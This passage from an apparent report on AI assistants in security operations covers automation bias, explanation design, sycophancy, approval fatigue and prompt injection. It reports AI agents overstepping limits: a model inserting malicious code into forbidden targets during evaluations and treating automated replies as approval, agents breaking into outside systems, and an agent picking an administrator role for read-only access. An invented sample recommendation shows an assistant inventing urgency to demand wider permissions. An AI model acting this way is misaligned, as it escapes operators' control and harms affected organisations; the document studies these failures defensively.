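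In the phishing experiment, people were also more likely to follow advice when the chatbot worded it firmly. An analyst who sees "this is benign" may drop a suspicion that she would have pursued after "this is probably benign".

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric (2025) compared a group using a language model with a group without one, and found that the model made routine decisions more accurate and consistent but increased automation bias, especially among people with low "resilience". According to Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), people with the model were better at spotting phishing and ranking password strength, but sometimes followed its mistakes on harder tasks, such as choosing defences against a sophisticated attacker.

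The finding about resilience may be partly circular, because *LLMs in Cybersecurity* uses "resilience" to mean how far people keep their independence and resist over-reliance on the model, and people who do that will show less automation bias. The difference between routine and hard tasks is more useful, since it suggests that an assistant's good record on everyday alerts may lead analysts to trust it on unusual ones, where it is less reliable.

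### Are experts less susceptible?

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from automation bias. Experts seem likely to follow wrong advice less often on tasks they know well, because they can judge the evidence directly, and some studies support this. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data or make decisions, many of them outside security. They found conflicting results on whether experts in the field showed automation bias, even among studies where the system did a similar job, offering one recommendation for a person to accept or reject. Parasuraman and Manzey had already found automation bias in experts using older systems. Expertise probably helps in some settings, but a SOC can't assume that its senior analysts are immune.

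Part of the difficulty is that "expert" can mean several things. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than more experienced analysts. He suggests that the junior analysts were in better practice because they do more phishing triage day to day. A manager with 15 years in security may be less of an expert on reported emails than someone who has spent the past six months reading them. Bono adjusted for experience but did not report whether beginners or veterans were more easily swayed by wrong verdicts, the comparison a SOC would find most useful.

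Experienced people may also be prone to what Ziadeh and Knoche call "customisation bias", in which people over-trust a system they have adjusted themselves because they mistake its output for their own knowledge. Ziadeh and Knoche note that experts tend to want more control over how an AI system works. Customisation bias could help explain why analysts at the university SOC kept more of the Companion's text when they had written its instructions.

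Workload can matter as much as skill, because an expert with 200 alerts to clear has little time to apply her expertise to each one. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded people sometimes follow an AI system to save effort and sometimes avoid it because it adds to their work, and that nobody yet knows what determines which they do.

### What rare attacks do to vigilance

People who watch for something rare tend to miss a larger share of it than people who watch for something common. They get used to finding nothing, and searching carefully begins to feel like wasted effort. None of these experiments made attacks as rare as they are in a SOC. Attacks made up a fifth of the emails in Bono's trial and half of the cases Tariq and colleagues used.

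The figures from a real SOC are far more extreme. In the Illinois records, about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a successful attack. If an assistant missed a tenth of those, roughly one benign verdict in 100,000 would be wrong. An analyst who checked 200 benign verdicts a day would find an error about once every two years (500 shifts), and would come to see checking as unnecessary because the verdicts were right every other time.

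Deferring to the AI is also more reasonable when its errors are rare. In the phishing trial, a typical control participant's suspicion raised the chance of an attack from 5% to about 11%. If only one benign verdict in 100,000 is wrong, the same suspicion raises the chance to about 0.002%, far below the 2% at which an alert would be worth investigating. To reach 2%, the analyst would need evidence about 2,000 times as likely to appear in an attack as in harmless activity. A connection to a server that only one criminal group uses would be strong enough, but a vague feeling that something is odd would not.

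An attentive analyst and an inattentive one would therefore close almost all the same alerts. They would differ only on the rare attack with strong evidence in the logs, which only the attentive analyst would notice. Their tickets could be identical for two years, so a SOC could take that long to learn which kind of analyst it had.

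## What should the assistant show and say to earn the right amount of trust?

If only one benign verdict in thousands is wrong, analysts won't catch it just by trying to pay attention. The recommendation has to make the error easy to see in the short time they spend reading it. Researchers have tested explanations, confidence scores, delays, and showing evidence without a verdict, mostly on small groups or on people outside security. The wording of the assistant's report also matters, and a SOC can set rules for it.

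### What analysts ask for

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC workers and interviewed 24. During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the signs of an attack and the next step. Many skipped details of how the model had weighed each feature of the alert. The interviewees also wanted local context. One manager said a confidence percentage would mean more if the tool showed how it had arrived at it.

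Most worryingly, participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst argued that extra information with only 60% accuracy would still save time on most alerts, and that analysts would learn from experience when to ignore it. But analysts learn little from experience about benign verdicts, since they seldom find out when an alert they closed was a real attack.

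Rastogi and colleagues also drew a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They based it on how interviewees talked about trust and detail and didn't check whether the trust was deserved, so the curve could look the same for a system that was usually wrong.

They recommend showing more detail to more senior analysts, and report a trial in which this cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% under basic explanations. The published summary doesn't give the number of participants. The measure also compares trust with the model's confidence, not its accuracy, so an analyst who believed everything an overconfident model claimed would get a perfect score.

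In their example of this design, a tier-1 analyst sees a label, a threat score of 91 out of 100, a short summary and an instruction to isolate the device. The timeline of log events appears only in the tier-2 view. This saves reading, but it gives the least evidence to the people who close most of the alerts.

### Four styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

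| Style | What it shows | Correct judgements | Seconds per alert | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A bar showing how likely the AI considers its answer | 65% | 18.4 | 54 |
| Written reasons | Two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 63 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 71 |
| Hybrid | A confidence bar, with reasons one click away | 82% | 19.1 | 78 |

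Rajhans calls the last column "trust calibration", but it is a questionnaire score rescaled to 0–100. A higher score means only that people trusted the system more. The study doesn't report how often they followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

The accuracy figures are more useful, though each rests on only 96 judgements. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary. No group worked without an explanation, so the study can't show whether any style was better than no explanation. In line with the earlier evidence on automation bias, 42% of participants said that with the confidence bar alone they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details, and novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

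### A simulation of confidence displays

Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, described earlier for its cost threshold, is also meant to compare displays, but each "interface" is only a rule for when a simulated analyst escalates. The rule for the display of raw confidence scores assumes that analysts wait for a high score before escalating, which an experiment would need to test.

Escalating at the cost-based threshold of a 9% chance of an attack, rather than at 50%, cut the total cost of errors about sixfold with one detection model and fifteenfold with the other. It also raised false alarms by 57% and 50%, respectively.

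The proposed display also has a flaw in how it labels uncertainty. It labels an alert "high uncertainty" when the chance of an attack is between 45% and 55%. A safety rule escalates such alerts even if they fall below the threshold, but the rule has no effect because the threshold is 9%. An alert with a 9% chance of being an attack gets the label "low uncertainty", even though the decision is closest there. Chowdhury and Tanvir's planned trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners might show whether that label misleads people.

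### Why explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely less on the wrong answers.

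A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any verdict, so fluency is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and its explanation sounds convincing for 95% of its right verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones. Before the analyst reads the explanation, the odds that the verdict is right are 9 to 1. A convincing explanation multiplies those odds by 95/90, which raises the probability from 90% to about 90.5%, so the analyst's trust should rise by only about half a percentage point.

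Now suppose the analyst checks whether the cited log records support the verdict, and that they do for 95% of right verdicts but only 30% of wrong ones. If the verdict passes that check, the probability that it is right rises to about 97%. The figures are invented, but they show why an explanation should help analysts check a verdict as well as understand it. Checking also has to be quick. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites a theory that people over-rely on AI partly because they judge that examining an explanation isn't worth the effort.

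Asking for more explanation may not help either. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts. Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

### Making the analyst think first

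A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three: giving an answer before seeing the AI's, waiting 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and having to click to see it. The 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a picture of a meal. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

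| Help from the AI | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right, although the drop could be due to chance.

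If those figures held in a SOC, which nobody has tested, forcing would reduce accuracy whenever the assistant was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. But accuracy is the wrong measure when a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 50 times as bad, forcing would be worthwhile whenever more than about 0.5% of benign verdicts were wrong, ignoring the analyst's time.

However, the three methods take very different amounts of time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 alerts takes up 100 minutes of a shift, unless analysts can use it to read the alert. Judging first requires a full investigation, often 10 to 20 minutes at the university SOC. A click takes a second or two. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three methods, which favours the click. But each participant answered only a dozen scored questions per design, and an analyst who clicks 200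 times a day may soon do it without thinking. Judging first makes more sense for a random sample of alerts, or for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

A SOC also shouldn't choose between designs by asking analysts which they prefer. Participants who liked or trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

Another approach, evaluative AI, lists the evidence for and against each possible verdict and leaves the choice to the analyst, so she has no verdict to defer to. But she has to weigh the evidence herself, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

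Experiments have had mixed results with this approach. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with ordinary recommendations on a task about house prices. According to Kornowicz, the approach improved people's decisions without slowing them down. In Kornowicz's own experiment, where people estimated whether four individuals earned more than the median income, it produced no significant improvement. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, possibly because they had to click to see it, whereas the earlier study showed some evidence by default.

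*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests a tool that learns which kinds of information helped in past investigations of network alerts. For a new alert, it shows only those kinds of information, with evidence for and against each type of attack. The 13 participants, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified 86.5% of alerts correctly with the tool and 65.4% without it. They took 142 seconds per alert with the tool and 187 without it.

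But the comparison group also saw evidence without a verdict. It saw all the evidence, so the experiment tested whether selecting evidence helps, not whether hiding the verdict does. Each percentage covers 52 judgements, and 11 more were correct with the tool. Seven of those 11 involved traffic that the underlying model had mistaken for an attack. On attacks the model had missed, the number of participants who answered correctly rose only from 11 to 12.

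The assistant's choice of evidence can also steer an analyst almost as strongly as a verdict. If the assistant lists five harmless signs and one suspicious one, she will probably conclude the alert is benign. She has no way of knowing whether the assistant left out a second suspicious sign.

### Links to raw evidence

A link to the exact record behind a claim takes an analyst little time to check, and none if she ignores it. A link to the SIEM's search page is much less useful because she has to repeat the search. At the university SOC, analysts began to use the assistant regularly only after it attached screenshots of its sources. One told Banstola and colleagues that trusting it more would require being able to "see the pathway" to its conclusion.

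In the pilot by Kim and colleagues, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

Links are the strongest option for everyday use because they are easy to provide and help analysts tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But they only help if analysts open them, so a SOC should still ask analysts to judge a sample of alerts before seeing the assistant's verdicts.

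### Separating findings from guesses

An assistant's report should separate what it observed from what it inferred. Rastogi and colleagues' example of a good explanation mixes the two. It turns three log entries into a story in which an attacker gained "brute-force access", took over administrator rights and possibly stole data. A brute-force attack means trying many passwords, but the log shows a single failed attempt and no successful login from outside. The explanation also cites a technique that uses the Windows command shell, although the log entries come from a Linux-style system. The story may be partly true, but a hurried analyst would probably take all of it as established. A better report would list the three events, each with a link, and then state separately that they might be steps in one attack.

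The report should also include searches that found nothing, worded so that the analyst doesn't take an empty result as proof of safety, as the ALERT-BENCH assistants often did. "No connections to this address in the firewall log between 09:00 and 10:00" is better than "No suspicious activity" because it lets her notice that the attack could have started at 08:50. Searches that failed to run need their own label, since they provide no evidence.

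Analysts may delete these caveats, as some did at the university, so a SOC should store the original recommendation alongside the final report.

### Stating confidence

When a language model writes "95% confident", that number is part of the text it generates, so a SOC should display it only after checking it against past cases, as described earlier. If there are too few cases, the assistant should say it has no reliable estimate.

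The wording of the number also matters. "5% chance of an attack, and this SOC investigates anything above 2%" is safer than "benign, 95% confident", which sounds like permission to close the alert. Singh and colleagues suggest presenting the ContextBuddy tool's confidence as a frequency, such as the number of similar cases that turned out to be attacks. A frequency also shows the analyst how many past cases the estimate is based on.

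The assistant's wording should be no more confident than the probability it gives, because firm wording swayed people in the phishing experiment by Tariq and colleagues. An assistant that gives a 30% chance of an attack shouldn't also write "this is benign".

### Responding to disagreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, which can include abandoning a correct answer when someone objects. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In the pilot by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer when people challenged it.

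Even a neutral request to reconsider can lead an assistant to drop sound verdicts. The ALERT-BENCH designs that reviewed their own work dropped many of them, although no analyst had objected.

A sycophantic assistant in a SOC would not protect against the analyst's mistakes. Suppose she wants to close a tunnel alert and asks, "Isn't this just the students again?" If the assistant agrees because of how she asked, the ticket will appear to record two independent judgements when there was only one. The agreement rate will also go up, which could be mistaken for growing trust.

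An assistant that never yields would be no better, because analysts often know things that it can't look up. It should judge an objection by whether it contains new information. "This is an approved test, and here is the change number" adds information that the assistant may be able to confirm, while "I disagree" adds none. If the assistant can't confirm the information, it should record that the new verdict depends on the analyst's statement.

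A SOC can use seeded cases to test whether the assistant changes its verdicts in response to evidence or just to objections. Testers object to some correct verdicts without evidence, and give the assistant real contrary evidence against some wrong ones. Ideally, it keeps all the correct verdicts and changes all the wrong ones. If it changes 40% of the verdicts in both groups, it is responding to the objections and ignoring the evidence.

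### Admitting errors

If the assistant finds that it searched the wrong hour, it should state the mistake, correct the verdict and identify any other alerts the mistake may have affected. The last step is the hardest because a language model usually starts each ticket with no memory of earlier ones. The SOC needs a separate record of searches and verdicts so that it can find and reopen the affected alerts.

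Admitting errors may reduce analysts' trust in the assistant somewhat, which is appropriate if they had trusted it too much. A specific admission can limit that loss of trust to the affected work. For example, "Searches of the mail log have been an hour off since Tuesday" gives analysts a reason to doubt some verdicts on email, but not the assistant's work on malware.

### Urgency and requests for access

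Some alerts are urgent because an intruder can spread to other machines within half an hour. The assistant should explain what could get worse, how soon, and what evidence suggests it. For example, it could say "Files are leaving this laptop now, 2 GB in the last ten minutes," so that the analyst can check the urgency. Saying only "Act immediately" pressures her without giving her anything to check, and if she approves the action without checking, her approval is not evidence that the assistant was right.

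The assistant also shouldn't use a live alert to argue for wider permissions. An analyst in the middle of an incident can't easily judge that request, and it is usually not her decision. Any request for access should go to whoever is responsible for the limits on the assistant's actions, along with its full record, including its mistakes. This is especially important because some AI agents have exceeded the authority they were given.

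AI developers have published similar expectations for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both call for honesty about uncertainty, warn against sycophancy and ask models to stay within their authority. These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, so a SOC still has to test what its own assistant does.

### One alert, two recommendations

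The two invented recommendations below are about the alert from the first section, in which an employee's laptop connected to a Cloudflare tunnel half an hour after her account logged in from a new country. The two assistants making them had the same records. Words in parentheses stand for links.

The poor one reads:

> CRITICAL: account takeover confirmed. An attacker in Portugal has stolen the employee's password and is controlling her laptop through a Cloudflare tunnel. Checks found no legitimate reason for the connection. Confidence: 98%. Isolate the laptop and disable the account immediately. Every minute of delay puts company data at risk. With permission to isolate machines, this assistant would already have stopped the attack. Grant it now.

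The good one reads:

> **It is uncertain whether this is an attack. Phone the employee before closing this alert or isolating her laptop.** **Observed:** At 09:12, her account logged in from Lisbon with the correct password and an approval on her phone (login record). It was her first login from Portugal in 12 months of records. At 09:42, her laptop, using the company's remote-access service, connected to a trycloudflare.com address (network record). **Inferred:** The same person may be behind both events, but no record links them. **Searched:** Three threat-intelligence services had no entry for the address, which proves little for a new tunnel. The laptop sent less than 5 MB to it between 09:42 and 10:05 (search). The travel calendar search failed to run. This assistant cannot see which program opened the tunnel. **Chance of an attack:** About 5%. Analysts fully investigated 60 earlier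 alerts with this combination, and three were attacks. **Next step:** Call the number in the staff directory. If she set up the tunnel, close the alert. If she did not, isolate the laptop and disable the account. If she does not answer by 10:20, escalate to tier 2.

The poor recommendation presents a guess as a fact. The records show a login and a connection, but not a stolen password or an attacker controlling the laptop. The good recommendation lists the same suspicion under "Inferred", so the analyst can see that no record supports it yet.

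"Checks found no legitimate reason" is also misleading. The threat-intelligence services had no entry for the address, and the travel calendar search, which might have found a legitimate reason, never ran. The good recommendation reports both facts, so the analyst knows the calendar is worth checking by hand.

The 98% has no stated basis. The 5% comes from only 60 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%, but the analyst can see how small the record is. The estimate is above the 2% threshold for investigating an alert but well below the level that would justify cutting the employee off from her work, so a phone call is a reasonable response. Using the directory number matters because an intruder who controls her account could answer an email or chat message.

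In the poor recommendation, the assistant creates urgency without any sign that data is leaving the laptop, then uses that urgency to ask for wider access. The good recommendation includes a deadline and instructions for when it passes. It would take perhaps half a minute longer to read, or about 100 minutes over 200 alerts, so the verdict and next step come first. For routine alerts, the assistant could show only the opening line and the main evidence, with the rest one click away.

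If the account turns out to have been stolen, the poor recommendation will look impressive because the assistant confidently named the attack and recommended the right action. An analyst who judges the assistant by that outcome will trust its next confident guess more, even though the records would have looked the same if the employee had been showing a customer a prototype.

Suppose the analyst answers the good recommendation with "She travels all the time, just close it." Frequent travel could explain the login but not the tunnel, so the assistant should point this out and keep its verdict. If the analyst adds that the employee shows prototypes to customers through these tunnels and has a demonstration booked for 09:45, the assistant should look for the booking and, if it finds one, change its verdict to benign.

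## What does withholding production access protect against, and what does it leave exposed?

If an assistant has no production access, its mistakes can't change a live system unless a person acts on them. This protects a SOC well against an assistant that recommends isolating the wrong machine. It protects much less against one that marks an attack benign, because the intruder benefits when nobody acts.

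### The same mistake on each side of the boundary

Suppose the employee whose laptop connected to a Cloudflare tunnel was only showing a customer a prototype, but the assistant concludes that an attacker has taken over her account. If the assistant has read-only credentials and a fixed set of checked queries, the mistake unfolds like this:

1. The assistant requests the employee's recent logins by calling one of its fixed functions. An ordinary program checks the form of the request and rejects it if it is malformed.
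2. The SIEM returns the records. It would refuse any attempt to change them, because the assistant's account can only read.
3. The assistant misinterprets the records and recommends isolating the laptop.
4. The laptop stays connected while the report waits for an analyst.
5. The analyst phones the employee, hears about the prototype and closes the alert.

The SOC loses a few minutes to the mistake. An assistant with production access could have isolated the laptop at step 4, in the middle of the demonstration, and the SOC would probably have found out when the employee complained. Withholding access protects equally well whether the model misread a log, invented a finding or followed text that an attacker had planted.

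Automated mistakes do the most damage when software repeats them faster than people can notice. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that caused its software to misidentify svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the software removed or quarantined the file. Those computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If the software had recommended removing the file instead of acting automatically, the first administrators to follow the advice would have broken a few computers and could have warned everyone else.

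The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was far larger, affecting about 8.5 million Windows computers, but it was caused by a faulty update that crashed the machines, not by a wrong verdict. McAfee's error is therefore the closer parallel to an assistant that isolates computers by itself.

Because real attacks are rare, such an assistant would often be wrong. If the invented assistant described earlier isolated a different machine for each of its 585 verdicts of "malicious", 495 of those machines would be isolated by mistake. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* therefore recommends limiting the number of automatic containments in a given period.

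Attackers could also exploit automatic containment by imitating an attack on a payment server so that the assistant takes the server offline. If the assistant has no production access, the same trick produces only a misleading report.

### Why instructions need permissions behind them

A SOC could instead let the assistant isolate machines but tell it to ask first. A test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, shows why that is risky. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would stay within the limits of a task. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

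Researchers put the model in simulated security exercises where it had to break into a named target. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. The researchers had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. In 29% of runs, the model tried to insert malicious code into outside software projects it was not permitted to target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

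The instructions listed the permitted networks but did not say that everything else was off limits. When the researchers added a sentence saying so and reran the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The model still broke the clearer instruction in about 8% of runs, and the true rate for those scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

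In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automated message to go ahead using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. An instructed approval step in a SOC could fail in the same way because, unlike an enforced one, it relies on the model to decide whether anyone has approved the action.

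The test can't show how often a SOC assistant would overstep. The model's task was to attack something, and it sometimes justified its actions by saying its surroundings looked simulated. OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of what it did. An assistant that looks up login records has far less reason to go beyond its instructions. But the rates of overstepping rose from one OpenAI model to the next, so a SOC that relies on instructions alone would have to retest those instructions whenever its supplier changed the model.

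AI agents have overstepped outside simulations too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes several cases from 2026. In July, agents escaped an internal OpenAI security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Agents that AISI was testing also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the institute had deliberately given those agents internet access and switched off the filters, and called the result "entirely unsurprising".

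In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the connection was already open, so the agents did not have to escape. An enforced limit on network access would probably have prevented both incidents. The OpenAI case shows that agents can also get through a boundary that someone tried to enforce.

A SOC's boundary could fail more simply, if an account labelled "read-only" has wider rights than anyone realises. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and a separate automated check blocked it. A SOC should therefore log in with the assistant's own credentials and try to isolate a test machine, and repeat the test whenever someone changes those credentials or adds a tool.

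### When a person carries out bad advice

The action boundary leaves the decision to a person, who may then make the change that the assistant could not. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested this with a deliberately corrupted chatbot. They told 15 people that the study was a trial of a new cybersecurity chatbot and asked them to set up a work laptop with its help. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock.

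The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on each person's first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had retrained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. The chatbot could only write text, so participants had to make every change themselves. Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none.

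Participants distrusted the corrupted chatbot on 17 of the 28 tasks with a reported rating, compared with 8 of 42 for the sound one, but they often followed its advice anyway. One participant with no experience of firewalls followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Participants best resisted bad advice on topics they already knew something about, such as screen locks. They were more easily persuaded to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection but can cause problems.

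SOC analysts would probably do better than the participants, since the researchers excluded security professionals and much of the advice was crude. The experiment also encouraged compliance by preventing participants from searching the internet and telling them to complete the tasks based on the chatbot's advice. It therefore shows that a corrupted assistant can weaken security through advice alone, but not how often that would happen in a SOC. An attacker might also wait, as the researchers did, until the assistant had earned some trust.

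Having an analyst make the changes does limit the damage from bad advice in one respect. Analysts usually change one machine at a time, so there is a chance to notice the problem before it spreads.

### When approval becomes routine

An approval step protects a SOC only if the person approving reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. The best recent figures come from programming, where Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

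That figure doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. A better test is to plant a harmful request, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the command the tester would have seen with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

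An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. People might add more if they saw only the requests the check could not classify confidently.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't harm them, and they may have been bored. Analysts responsible for a real network would probably catch more than 13.6%. The fall over a session is still worrying, because analysts also see many similar requests in a shift.

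How a system asks for approval seems to matter. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections may have been a matter of taste, but a plan gives people something they can evaluate. At the university SOC, analysts who had to file a report in their own name deleted about a third of the assistant's proposed actions. A SOC might therefore ask for one decision per case, such as "Isolate this laptop, which the finance director is using for a call", instead of approval for each command. The approval should cover only the steps listed, so the assistant can't add others later.

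People may also remove the approval step. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In a SOC, only an administrator should be able to change that setting, since an analyst with 200 alerts to clear has a strong reason to turn the checks off.

### Why closing an alert is an action

Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but it usually ends the investigation. If an assistant wrongly isolates a laptop, the owner complains and an analyst reconnects it. If it wrongly closes the alert for a real attack, nobody complains, and the mistake stands until someone finds the intruder another way.

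That can take weeks. In a survey by ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, organisations reported that intruders went undetected for two and a half weeks on average. ITPro's *Every hour ransomware goes undetected drastically increases its potential blast radius* also reports that 30% blamed alert fatigue for missing the first signs. The survey relies on what respondents remembered and chose to report, but even a much shorter stay would far exceed the time an analyst takes to approve an isolation.

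CISA's guidance on AI agents recommends human approval for high-impact actions. By that standard, closing the alert for a real attack needs approval at least as much as isolating a laptop does. A SOC can't know in advance which alerts come from real attacks, so it has to decide for each kind of alert whether the assistant may close it.

*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* advises against closing alerts automatically unless the assistant's confidence is high. This rule is too loose, because even "benign, 95% sure" leaves a 5% chance of an attack, which is above the 2% threshold, and the stated confidence may be too high. The SOC should instead check how many alerts of that kind turned out to be attacks after the assistant marked them benign.

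An assistant can also keep analysts from seeing an alert without closing it. Suppose it sorts 1,000 alerts by urgency and analysts have time for the first 600. An attack in 700th place gets no more attention than if the assistant had closed it. Lowering an alert's severity or merging it with another as a duplicate can have the same effect. Analysts don't properly look at between a quarter and two thirds of alerts, so an assistant that can sort the queue has much of the power of one that can close alerts.

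A SOC can make a wrong closure easier to undo by linking alerts about the same machine or account. If an analyst closes the tunnel alert at 09:50 and the laptop triggers an alert about a large upload at 11:00, the SIEM should reopen the first alert and show the two together. This helps only if the intruder does something else that triggers an alert, so the SOC still needs to recheck a random sample of closed alerts.

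### Text that attackers write

An assistant that investigates attacks has to read text that attackers wrote. Attackers choose the wording of a phishing email, the name of a malicious file and the username typed into a login page, and much of this ends up in the logs. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is analysing as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. This is why prompt injection works, and why telling the model to ignore planted instructions reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

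Withholding production access stops an attacker from using prompt injection to make the assistant take actions such as disabling an account or switching off a firewall. But the attacker may only want a verdict of "benign", which the assistant can write without any special permission. Withholding access therefore gives little protection against the kind of injection that is probably most useful to an intruder.

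Published tests mostly measure whether planted text can make an agent do something harmful. In July 2025, US government testers found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Their method combined planted text with ordinary software flaws and worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Some newer systems resist planted text much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models protected by the automated check, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's comparable protection. But the testers had prepared the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the system in use. An attack also counted as successful only if it led to something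 like data theft or fraud, so a SOC can't tell from this result how often planted text would change a verdict from malicious to benign.

Several defences work together:

- **Passing on less free text.** An ordinary program can extract the time, address and account from a log entry, so that the model sees the attacker's own words only when it needs them.
- **Screening what remains.** A separate check can look for text that seems to address an AI system. Ordinary log entries seldom contain such text, so finding some is a reason to escalate the alert.
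- **Using records the attacker can't write.** A file name is whatever the attacker chose, but a network sensor records independently how much data left the laptop. A benign verdict should rest on at least one such record.
- **Keeping some alerts out of the model's hands.** A fixed rule can send every alert about an administrator's account to a person, whatever the assistant's verdict.

Attackers can also delete or suppress log entries, so *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* recommends flagging missing data. It also warns that attackers may stage harmless activity so that the SOC records it as benign. For example, an intruder might trigger a series of innocent tunnel alerts, wait for the SOC to get used to them, and then use a tunnel to steal files. This attack needs no deceptive text, because the SOC's own records label similar alerts as benign.

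### What read access can leak

An assistant that investigates alerts may need to see employees' names, login times and emails, and perhaps passwords typed into the wrong box. If it runs on a supplier's computers, every investigation sends some of this outside the organisation. Banstola and colleagues avoided this by running their model on a machine inside the SOC, so internal addresses and identities never left the university's network. But this limits a SOC to models that fit on its own hardware.

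A local model can still leak data through its tools. A look-up on an outside website sends information to that site, and an attacker who has misled the assistant could use the connection to extract confidential data. Data can also leak without an attacker. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. Unauthorised reading can itself do harm. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, Help Net Security reports.

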